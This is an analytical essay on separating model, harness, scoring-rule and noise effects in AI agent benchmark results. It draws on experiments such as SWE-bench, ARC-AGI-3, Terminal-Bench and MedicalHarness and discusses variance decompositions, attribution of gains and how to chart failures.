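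In one well-known example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so the 9.5-point difference between harnesses was about twice the range among the six models. These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor, and conditions other than the harness may also have differed. The six models' scores were close partly because they were the top six.

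Their own experiment is better controlled. They wrote three harnesses and used them to test GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retried temporary failures. The full harness also checked the model's work, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

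| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. In a sum-of-squares breakdown of these nine scores, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3%, and the interaction between the two for 9%.

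This is good evidence that a harness *can* matter much more than the model, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because the choice of systems favoured that result. Zhang and colleagues picked three models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and three harnesses chosen to range from bare to elaborate. They also allowed only 50 steps, and in the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something else. The researchers do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds generally.

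They also count six changes out of a possible nine in the order of two models. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one extra pass in 200 runs.

### Why other experiments point the other way

Dan and colleagues found almost the opposite. They ran three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, in mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with more tools, Pi and OpenCode.

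| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3% and the interaction 0.4%. The harness appears to matter about 40 times less than in *MedicalHarness*, where it explained 12% by itself and another 12% through its interaction with the model. In that study, the model explained 58% and variation between repeated runs explained the remaining 18%.

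Most of this gap arises because the two analyses divide by different total variances. Dan and colleagues analysed single runs, each of which passes or fails, while *MedicalHarness* analysed scores averaged over many tasks. Suppose one harness passes 50% of its runs and another passes 60%, which most people would call a large difference. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is about $0.55\times0.45=0.2475$, and the variance between the two harness averages is $0.05^2=0.0025$, so the harness explains only 1% of the variance in single runs. If the analysis uses only the two averages, the harness explains all of the variance.

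To make the three experiments comparable, the table gives each factor's share of the differences between average scores, excluding variation between repeated runs. The last column is the variance across harnesses divided by the variance across models.

| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% | 0.2 |
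| *MedicalHarness* | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.2–0.6 |

The last two now look fairly similar, with 20% and 30% for the harness and its interaction together. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues still differs from them, probably mainly because of the choice of models. Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Without it, the ratio rises from 0.2 to about 0.8, although the remaining differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. In *MedicalHarness*, the ratio on the questions about long patient histories also rose, from 0.64 with all five models to 1.45 with three of them.

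Very easy or very hard tasks also limit how much a harness can change a model's score. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed at least 95% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in every harness, so no harness could have added ten points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved between 21 and 32 depending on the harness. The harness also affected token use where it did not affect accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

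No system in *MedicalHarness* passed more than about 10% of the clinical data tasks. On those tasks, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variation, and the interaction between model and harness accounted for 14%. With five models, five harnesses and three repetitions, chance alone would produce about 13%, so there may have been almost no real interaction.

Time limits can also change the result. Buchanan and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench that a slow harness may only need more time. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes and gave one more try when an attempt ran out of time without passing, which would have reduced any penalty for slowness.

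*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 research problems, tested the model HY4 in two harnesses, DSH and CodeBuddy, with five runs per task. HY4 scored 11.0 points higher in DSH. Swapping one model for another within the same harness changed the score by 5.1 to 6.0 points in three comparisons. The benchmark scores a timeout as zero. Leaving out the runs that timed out reduced the harness gap to 8.6 points, so most of the gap was not due to timeouts.

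*DeltaScience* concludes that, among the swaps it tested, changing the harness mattered more than changing the model. However, only one model ran in two harnesses, and the model swaps were between fairly close competitors. The 95% intervals also overlap: 6.7 to 15.4 points for the harness swap and 1.5 to 10.5 for the largest model swap. About 2 of the 11 points gained from the harness swap came from 11 chemistry planning tasks on which HY4 scored zero in CodeBuddy, apparently because that harness could not work with the specialised tools. Someone who never needs those tools should expect a smaller gain.

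These experiments suggest that the harness can easily matter more than the choice between two frontier models of similar ability. When the models differ clearly in ability, the model matters more. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models, so the other results qualify it more than they refute it. But the claim depends heavily on this restriction, because almost any harness difference will look large beside the difference between models chosen for being nearly equal.

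### More tasks cannot replace more harnesses

A fixed-harness comparison on thousands of tasks can give a very precise ranking that changes in the next harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how serious this problem is on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models based on $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, it is

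$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_in_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ comes from models doing better on some tasks than others, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are equal, reliability with two harnesses cannot exceed $1/(1+1/2)=0.67$, however many tasks there are. With six harnesses, the limit is 0.86.

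Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model reliabilities by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, the estimate would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so these estimates are rough. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. When they pooled all nine benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or harnesses varied more in overall performance. They found that changing the harness probably has more effect on which tasks a system solves than changing the model does. Two harnesses with the same average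 score may therefore fail on quite different tasks.

Too few tasks cause the opposite problem. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They used 15 tasks and ran each model once per task in each harness. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another, and the models' ranking also changed between harnesses. The choice of harness explained more than three times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of model.

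They then repeated one of the twelve combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary tool calls, without changing anything. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two of the 15 tasks changed from fail to pass. That 13-point difference is half the largest harness effect they had found.

The drop for GPT-4o is no more certain. GPT-4o passed six tasks only in the better harness and two only in the worse one. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +61 points. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues acknowledge that none of their harness differences is statistically significant. The experiment is a reasonable pilot, but its threefold ratio is too uncertain to use as a measure of how much harnesses matter.

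Comparing the same tasks under both conditions lets an evaluator measure the difference more precisely with a moderate sample. In *DeltaScience*, HY4's score had a 95% interval of 30.0 to 46.9 in DSH and 20.5 to 34.8 in CodeBuddy. The intervals overlap because some sets of 65 tasks would be much harder than others. But a hard task is hard in both harnesses, so subtracting the scores task by task cancels most of that uncertainty. The interval for the difference was about 9 points wide and did not include zero.

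### Prompts and tools in question-answering tests

Rewording the prompt made no clear difference in Epoch AI's trial on GPQA-Diamond, but instructions about how to deliver the answer can matter much more.

In *MedicalHarness*, one set of 23 questions asks for a fact from a long patient history, such as a dose or a laboratory value. The agents had to write the answer to a file, but 17% of the answers appeared only in the final reply, and the researchers accepted these. If they had graded only the file, the model Nemotron would have scored 20–43%, depending on the harness, instead of 55–71%, and a different harness would have ranked first for another model.

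The harnesses also differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were. The researchers made ten comparisons, testing five models on these questions and on the medical calculations. In eight of them, average scores on the questions that every harness had answered differed by only 2 to 6 points across harnesses. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. If evaluators publish the answer rate beside the score, readers can see which of the two a new prompt has improved.

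Access to tools can change what a question-answering test measures, so scores with and without tools are best treated as results on two different tests. Without the patient history, the 23 questions were impossible to answer, and the score was zero. A simple search of the whole record found 4 of the answers. The best combination of model and harness, which could open and search the files over many steps, answered 86% correctly. *MedicalHarness* cites an experiment on GAIA, a test of general questions that often require browsing or reading files, in which the harness changed accuracy by up to 28 points.

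More tools do not always help, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

An evaluator who tests several prompts should choose the best one on separate practice tasks. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, so choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same tasks makes it look better than it is. Worked examples in a prompt should also be checked for overlap with the test questions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues note that other researchers found such overlap in one of τ-bench's own prompts.

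### Switching off one component at a time

Comparing whole harnesses can show that one is better without showing why. For example, the full harness of Zhang and colleagues differs from their minimal one in more than a dozen settings. An evaluator can test whether a component matters by removing it and leaving the rest unchanged, which researchers call an *ablation*.

*MedicalHarness* introduces a small harness, MH-Lab, with three switches. *Context management* summarises old history when the prompt gets too long. *Planning* keeps a list of finished and unfinished steps in view. *Direct tools* lists every tool in the prompt. When it is off, the model has to search for a tool and then call it through a general-purpose command. The table shows the results for 24 tasks in which the agent used hospital and insurance websites.

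| Version of the harness | Qwen3.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 44% | 18% |
| Change without context management | −39 points | −17 points |
| Change without planning | 0 points | −18 points |
| Change without direct tools | 0 points | −15 points |

The run records explain most of these changes. Without summaries, the history exceeded the prompt limit in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen. Without the plan, GPT-OSS tended to stop early, and its median run length fell from about 176 turns to 63. Without direct tools, the models found the right tool but called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the calculation tasks, this happened in 95 of 96 runs with Qwen. The score stayed the same, but Qwen used three times as many tokens.

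The losses from removing each component can't be added together, so it would be wrong to say that planning contributes 18 points and context management another 17. For GPT-OSS the losses total 50 points, although the complete harness scored only 18%. On long tasks a run may need all three components to succeed, so removing any one of them loses nearly the whole score.

Removing a component can have no effect if another component does the same job. Adding a component to a bare harness will make it seem useless if it works only together with another, as with Wang and Sang's template and parser. Testing every combination requires eight versions of the harness for three components and 1,024 for ten. A practical compromise is to remove each component alone, then test pairs that do similar jobs or depend on each other.

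A component can affect a run only if it is active. The researchers limited prompts in MH-Lab to about 65,000 tokens so that summarising would happen often. In the five released harnesses, which allowed longer prompts, summarising happened in only 2% to 5% of runs. Context management therefore explains little of the difference between those harnesses, despite its large effect in the ablation. Evaluators should count how often each component was active before generalising from an ablation.

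Sometimes the evaluator can change a setting in a released harness instead. Hermes, one of the five, also hides some tools until the model searches for them. When the researchers turned this feature off, Qwen's score on 12 of the website tasks rose from 17% to 50%. The difference is only four tasks, but it fits what they saw in MH-Lab, where models often failed to call the tools they had found.

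## Splitting a benchmark gain between its causes

Readers of benchmark results rarely have an ablation. They usually have two published scores, the newer one higher, and several changes between them. To work out what improved, they need a list of the changes and scores for some versions of the system with only some of those changes.

### What changed along with the score

The list should cover the model, its reasoning effort, the harness, the time and memory limits, the benchmark version, and the rule for lost or repeated runs. Developers often change several of these together. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reported that web tasks ran 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It credited the new model and an updated Codex harness jointly, so a developer with a different harness can't tell how much of the speedup to expect.

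Scoring rules can change along with the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the benchmark's public games in their harness, Schema, compared with 13.33% in the standard harness. But they also took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. This can only raise the result, so the harness doesn't account for all of the 82-point gain. It probably accounts for most of it, since a second attempt in the standard harness would hardly have brought Sol near 95%.

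The rule for unfinished work matters too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks a task as incorrect if the model did not produce complete output.

Revising the older model's score also changes the measured gain. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's launch page first gave Sol 5.5% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and later 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the revision reduced its apparent gain over Sol by six points without any change to Astra.

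### The order of the changes

In the four-cell grid from the previous section, the old model scored 50% in the old harness and 56% in the new one. The new model scored 54% and 64%. The company that replaced both gained 14 points, which can be divided in several ways.

| Method | Harness | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the harness first | 6 | 8 | – |
| Change the model first | 10 | 4 | – |
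| Average the two orders | 8 | 6 | – |
| Show the interaction separately | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 14. The first two differ because 4 of the points appear only when the new model runs in the new harness, and whichever change comes second gets credit for them. If $y_{mh}$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, with 0 for old and 1 for new, then

$$y_{11}-y_{00}=(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{01}-y_{00})+I,$$

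where $I=y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$ is the interaction.

The four scores give no reason to prefer one order over the other. The company may have released the harness in March and the model in June, so that its users saw a gain of 6 points and then one of 8. If it had swapped the release dates, the final system would have been the same, but the other change would have appeared to help more. Averaging treats the two orders equally by giving each change half of the interaction, as the Shapley value does.

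People making a decision may not need to split the gain. Going back to the old harness would lower the company's score by 10 points, and going back to the old model would lower it by 8. Each figure is correct for that change alone, but together they add up to 18 points, more than the whole gain, because both include the interaction.

The average can be badly misleading when the interaction is large. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bookkeeping tasks for fictional companies and scored them by the share of grading criteria they met. It also varied how much each model could spend on tokens per task. Here are the results for two of the models at the lowest and highest budgets.

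| | $1 per task | $50 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.8% | 55.2% |

Suppose a firm switches from Muse Spark with a $1 budget to Claude Fable 5 with a $50 budget and gains 8 points. If the budget changes first, it adds 4.7 points and the model adds 3.3. If the model changes first, the score falls by 35.4 points, and the budget then adds 43.4. Averaging the two orders attributes 24 points to the budget and −16 to the model, which makes the switch to Fable look like a mistake even though Fable is the better model at $50.

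The four scores make the reason clear. Fable's tokens are expensive, and at $1 it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. The interaction is almost 39 points, much larger than the gain that the firm wanted to explain. (The firm might also want to know that Fable spent an average of $32.36 per run at the higher budget, and Muse Spark $5.25.)

Six changes produce 64 possible configurations and 720 possible orders, so it is usually better to keep as many conditions as possible the same and treat related changes, such as new prompts and tools, as one change.

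### Two Astra models on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides a real four-cell grid. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness and in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both results. The table uses GPT-6 Astra's best score in each harness.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
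|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gain from the lowest score to the highest is 37.3 points. If the harness changes first, the harness accounts for 37.2 of those points and the model for 0.1. If the model changes first, the harness accounts for 29.7 and the model for 7.6. The harness therefore accounts for about four fifths or more of the gain in either order.

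The interaction is −7.5 points. The scoring scale would have forced a negative value in any case, because GPT-6 Astra already scored within 0.1 points of the maximum in the Provider Adapter and left later models almost no room to improve. A negative interaction can also mean that the benefits of two changes partly overlap. That may be true here too, since a better model may write better notes and need less help from the harness.

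The scale also does not measure improvements beyond the human baseline, because a system gets full marks if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. At maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra already used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. The number of actions or the cost is therefore a better measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra plays better in that harness.

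The order of changes can greatly affect how much of a gain is credited to reasoning effort. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 62.7% at the maximum setting. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% and 98.6%. Someone who raised the effort before changing the harness would credit effort with 27.5 points of the total gain, while someone who changed the harness first would credit effort with 1.9 points.

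One of the four scores is often missing. Much of the coverage of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had made the same comparison, and later explained that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. Changing the model within the standard harness raised the score by 54.9 points, and changing the harness then added the other 37.2.

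Calculating the split in the other order requires Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same private games. We can estimate it roughly from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the features also added 25 points on the private games, the harness would account for 25 points of the full gain and the model for 67. If they instead multiplied the score by the same factor, the harness would account for about 15 points and the model for 77. The model therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in all three calculations, unlike in the comparison between the two Astra models.

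### More completed runs or better results

A score can also rise because the system completes more of its planned runs. Suppose the old version completes 94% of its planned runs and passes 50% of those, so it passes 47.0% of all planned runs. The new version completes 99% and passes 52% of those, which raises the overall pass rate to 51.5%.

With $c$ for the share completed and $s$ for the pass rate among completed runs, the gain is

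$$c_1s_1-c_0s_0=(c_1-c_0)\frac{s_0+s_1}{2}+(s_1-s_0)\frac{c_0+c_1}{2}.$$

The first term is 5% of 51%, or about 2.6 points from completion. The second is 2% of 96.5%, or about 1.9 points from better results. The formula averages over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, but the order hardly matters here because both changes are small.

The formula assumes that the runs the old version lost would have passed about as often as the others. This is often false, because runs of hard tasks are more likely to break. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

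With 1,000 planned runs, the new version completes 50 more than the old one. If only 10 of those 50 pass, completion contributed 1.0 point and better results contributed the other 3.5, so the formula ranks the two causes in the wrong order. An evaluator can check for this by finding which tasks the old version did not complete and how often the new version passes them.

A gain that looks like better reasoning may come almost entirely from the model finishing more of its answers. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a very small Qwen model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

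Two other results support completion as the explanation. The unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. When Astra edited a small Gemma model that rarely gets stuck, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. By the definitions used here, the edit changed the model, but turning off long reasoning in the workflow would have produced about the same gain.

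The formula can mislead when the grader accepts answers from replies that hit the limit. The grader must have done so here, because only about 7% of the original replies finished, yet 7.9% were correct. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a pass rate above 100%. Evaluators should count correct answers separately among finished and unfinished runs before splitting a gain this way.

### Gains too small to split

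Some gains are too small to be worth splitting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where one might expect identical outputs. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

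If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Two identical systems would then differ by up to 4 points in 95% of comparisons. The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four scores, so its standard deviation is 3 points. A 4-point interaction like the one in the grid could easily be chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend working out the necessary number of runs in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator needs about

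$$k=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

repetitions of the benchmark in each configuration, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate from a single repetition. A 2-point gain between two systems requires 9 repetitions of each. The 4-point interaction requires 5 repetitions of all four combinations, which is 10,000 runs on a benchmark with 500 tasks.

Comparing the systems task by task, as *DeltaScience* did with its two harnesses, also reduces the noise. For each task $i$, the evaluator subtracts the old system's pass rate from the new one's to get $d_i$. The gain and its approximate 95% interval are then

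$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $N$ is the number of tasks.

Suppose an old system and a new one attempt the same 500 tasks once each and score 60% and 64%. The new system passes 70 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 50 that the old one passes. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of ±6.0 points on the 4-point gain. A paired calculation, which compares the systems task by task, reduces the margin to ±4.3 points, but the true gain could still be zero.

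Most of the remaining margin comes from variation in the models' replies, and only more runs can reduce that part. If the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks is 0.10, as in the earlier calibration example, five runs per task would narrow the margin to about 2.4 points. The gain would then clearly be real, but the evaluator would still have trouble dividing it into parts of one or two points.

A gain is also more convincing when it is similar across several models. Zhang and colleagues describe a search tool called WarpGrep that added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro and changed which of two models ranked first. A gain of that size from a single run would be weak evidence. Even when several models show similar gains, a change in rank between two close competitors remains uncertain.

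### A Terminal-Bench gain with the same model

The cause of a benchmark gain is much easier to identify when the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by Trivedy in which a system's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with no change of model. The developer had changed the prompt, the software between the model and its tools, and the way the agent checked its work. If the machines, time limits and reasoning effort were also the same, all 13.7 points can be attributed to the workflow.

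This result does not show which of the three changes helped. It also covers only one row of the grid. Another model might gain less from the added checking if it already checks its work, or more if it tends to stop too early.

The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is equivalent to about 12 of them. The 66.5% score does not correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it is probably an average over several runs and more reliable than a score from one run per task. With one run per task, the margin would be about 14 points if the scores were treated as independent, and even this gain would be uncertain. A bigger concern is that developers who improve a harness while watching its score on these 89 tasks may fit it to them. A rerun on the repaired version of the benchmark, or preferably on new tasks, would show how much of the gain carries over.

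### Whether a failure breakdown predicts gains

A breakdown of failures by cause seems to offer a quick way to estimate how much fixing one cause could help. If 20% of a system's failures come from the workflow, a perfect workflow should remove at most 20% of them. Benchek and colleagues published both a breakdown and a harness experiment for their accounting benchmark, so readers can compare the two.

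To break down the failures, Benchek and colleagues had a language model label 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning failures. Typically the agent found the right documents, often calculated the right intermediate figures, and then applied them wrongly. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission to release $15,000. None of the failures involved the use of tools. The team estimated that a better harness could address at most 17% to 36% of the failures, depending on the model.

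They then ran eight models in a plain harness and in one built with Ramp, a finance software company, to resemble Ramp's own harness. The second harness blocked repeated tool calls, checked the arguments of each call, and let the agent hand parts of the job to other agents. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 points. Without Grok 4.5, which gained 7.5, the average was 0.3.

| Model | Share a harness could address | Highest possible gain | Actual change |
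|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17% | 7 points | −0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 36% | 17 points | −2.8 |

The third column is the share multiplied by the points each model missed, which assumes that the sampled failures represent all the missed points. Both results are below the ceiling, so the breakdown passes this rather easy test. It predicted the results poorly, because the model with more room for improvement had the larger drop in score. Neither drop is statistically significant, though, and two models are too few to show a pattern. Grok 4.5, the only model with a clear gain, was not in the breakdown.

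The ceiling is also imprecise. The 17% figure (4 failures out of 24) is consistent with a true share from 7% to 36%, and the 36% figure (8 out of 22) is consistent with one from 20% to 57%.

An actual gain can fall short of the ceiling because a new harness repairs only some of the workflow errors and may introduce others. A run that gets past one fault can also fail on the next, as when the medical agents found all the records and then ran out of tokens reading them.

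The gain can also exceed the ceiling, because a harness can sometimes prevent errors that look like the model's. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 game replays along with the models' reasoning. This prompted OpenAI's researchers to read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and they too thought the model seemed rather unintelligent. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Then they noticed that the harness was deleting its reasoning after every move. The score nearly tripled with a new harness, whereas a reader who had labelled those failures "poor planning" would have predicted almost no gain.

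Zhang and colleagues cite APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional services work, as evidence that the harness matters. They report that agents on it failed mainly in execution and orchestration, and much less often because they lacked knowledge. This need not contradict the accounting results, because the two studies could classify the same failure differently. If an agent knows the accounting rules and finds the right file but uses the wrong figure, one study could call this an execution failure and the other a reasoning failure. Only the accounting study tested whether a new harness would prevent such failures, and found that it mostly would not.

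Logs can mislead about budgets in the same way. Benchek and colleagues' agents scored higher when their token budget was raised, but at any given budget they scored lower on the tasks where they spent more tokens. That pattern mainly reflected difficulty rather than harm from the extra tokens, because hard tasks use more tokens and still go badly. A breakdown is a good way to choose which repair to try first, but measuring the gain requires trying the repair.

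### The case for crediting the whole system

One option is not to split the gain at all, because users buy or build a complete system whose parts often have no separate value. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics processors by removing parts of the model and storing the rest at low precision. Without this compression, the model would not have fit in memory and the system would have scored nothing. But it would be unreasonable to credit compression with all 87 points, since the agents that wrote and tested the solutions were also necessary. Frieder concludes that the result came from many complementary choices.

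OpenAI makes a related argument about ARC-AGI-3. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so it wants evaluators to test them that way. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them also affects the gap between OpenAI's models and its competitors'. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard harness and by 2.5 with provider adapters.

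Crediting the whole system is right for someone who will use the whole system, which is less common than it sounds. TNW points out that an assembled system achieved the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI sells the model. Any developer can turn on the same features through OpenAI's API, but a company with its own harness may not have done so, and may already have built equivalents. It should look for the new model's gain in a harness similar to its own. If nobody has published one, it can fill in the two cells it needs by running the old and new models in its own harness, on its own tasks.

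## Displaying and reporting the breakdown

Many readers will see a failure breakdown only as a chart, often copied without the surrounding text. The chart therefore has to make clear whether its percentages are of all runs or only failed runs, because the same counts can suggest opposite conclusions depending on the denominator.

### Shares of failures and counts of runs

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks once each.

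| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 40 | 20 |
| Model errors | 20 | 15 |
| All other errors | 20 | 5 |
| Model errors as a share of failures | 50% | 75% |
| Model errors as a share of all runs | 20% | 15% |

B made fewer model errors, but their share of failures rose from half to three quarters because the other errors fell faster. Shares of failures always add up to 100%, so fixing one problem makes the remaining ones look bigger. From a chart of failures alone, many readers would conclude that B has the weaker model.

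The main chart should therefore show counts over all runs. A table beside it can give shares of failures, which help a developer decide what to fix next in one system.

A table in *HALO* has the same problem. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 52 optical design tasks in three workflows. In the fixed workflow, the software follows the same steps every time. The structured agent chooses its own steps but has to use the same simulation interface, while the coding agent writes its own simulation code. Each model attempted each task once per workflow, for a total of 260 runs in each workflow. The table covers only the failures, but the pass counts can be calculated from the success rates given elsewhere in the paper.

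| Outcome | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 160 | 127 | 145 |
| Timeout or incomplete evaluation | 29 | 34 | 33 |
| File or path error | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Code, tool or API error | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Simulator or runtime error | 34 | 16 | 13 |
| Missing or invalid result | 4 | 38 | 13 |
| Wrong setup | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| Design missed its target | 24 | 19 | 6 |
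| All runs | 260 | 260 | 260 |

The structured agent timed out more often than the fixed workflow (34 runs against 29), yet timeouts made up a smaller share of its failures (25.6% against 29.0%). Someone who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the fixed workflow timed out more often.

The six missed targets in the last column aren't evidence that the coding agent produced better designs, because a run that crashes in its own code may never produce a design to judge. Each failure has one label, for the main problem at the end of the run, so fixing those crashes could increase the number of missed targets.

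The table also pools the five models, which hides that the better workflow depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 43 of 52 tasks as a coding agent and 38 in the fixed workflow, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 18 as a coding agent and 27 in the fixed workflow.

Even a rate over all runs can mislead if it treats small and large errors alike. In their benchmark of everyday jobs, Huang and colleagues score each component of a task from 1 to 5 and count any score below 5 as a deduction, in both passing and failed runs. Frontier models had 57.3 deductions per 100 components and low-cost models had 76.2. But 72% of the frontier models' deductions were for a score of 4, compared with 44% for the low-cost models. Leaving out these mild deductions widens the gap, to about 16 per 100 for the frontier models and 43 for the low-cost models.

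### What each display leaves out

A good default is a stacked bar for each system that includes every planned run. Readers can then see the pass rate and the causes of failure together and compare systems directly. However, some charts that appear to show all runs leave out runs that were dropped earlier.

In the bars for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues divide each system's runs into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. The bars leave out the roughly 27% of runs lost to infrastructure failures. That is reasonable for a chart about how agents behave, but it doesn't show how often each system broke down. If a system lost 27% of its runs and its bar shows 60% passing, it passed only 44% of the runs it started. A grey segment for lost runs would make this visible.

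The chart also needs a rule for runs that fit two categories. A run that times out after producing correct work is both a pass and a timeout, so it should have its own colour or a note on which category it was counted in.

A failure bar can also mix failed work with broken rules, so work that is correct but disqualified should have its own segment. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing software with a visible interface, such as web pages and games. On the 36 web tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made 3 correct repairs when it could only read and run code, and 18 when it could also see and operate the application. Its successes nevertheless fell from 3 to 0, because all 18 repairs failed a separate check on which tools the agent had used and whether it had looked at the screen.

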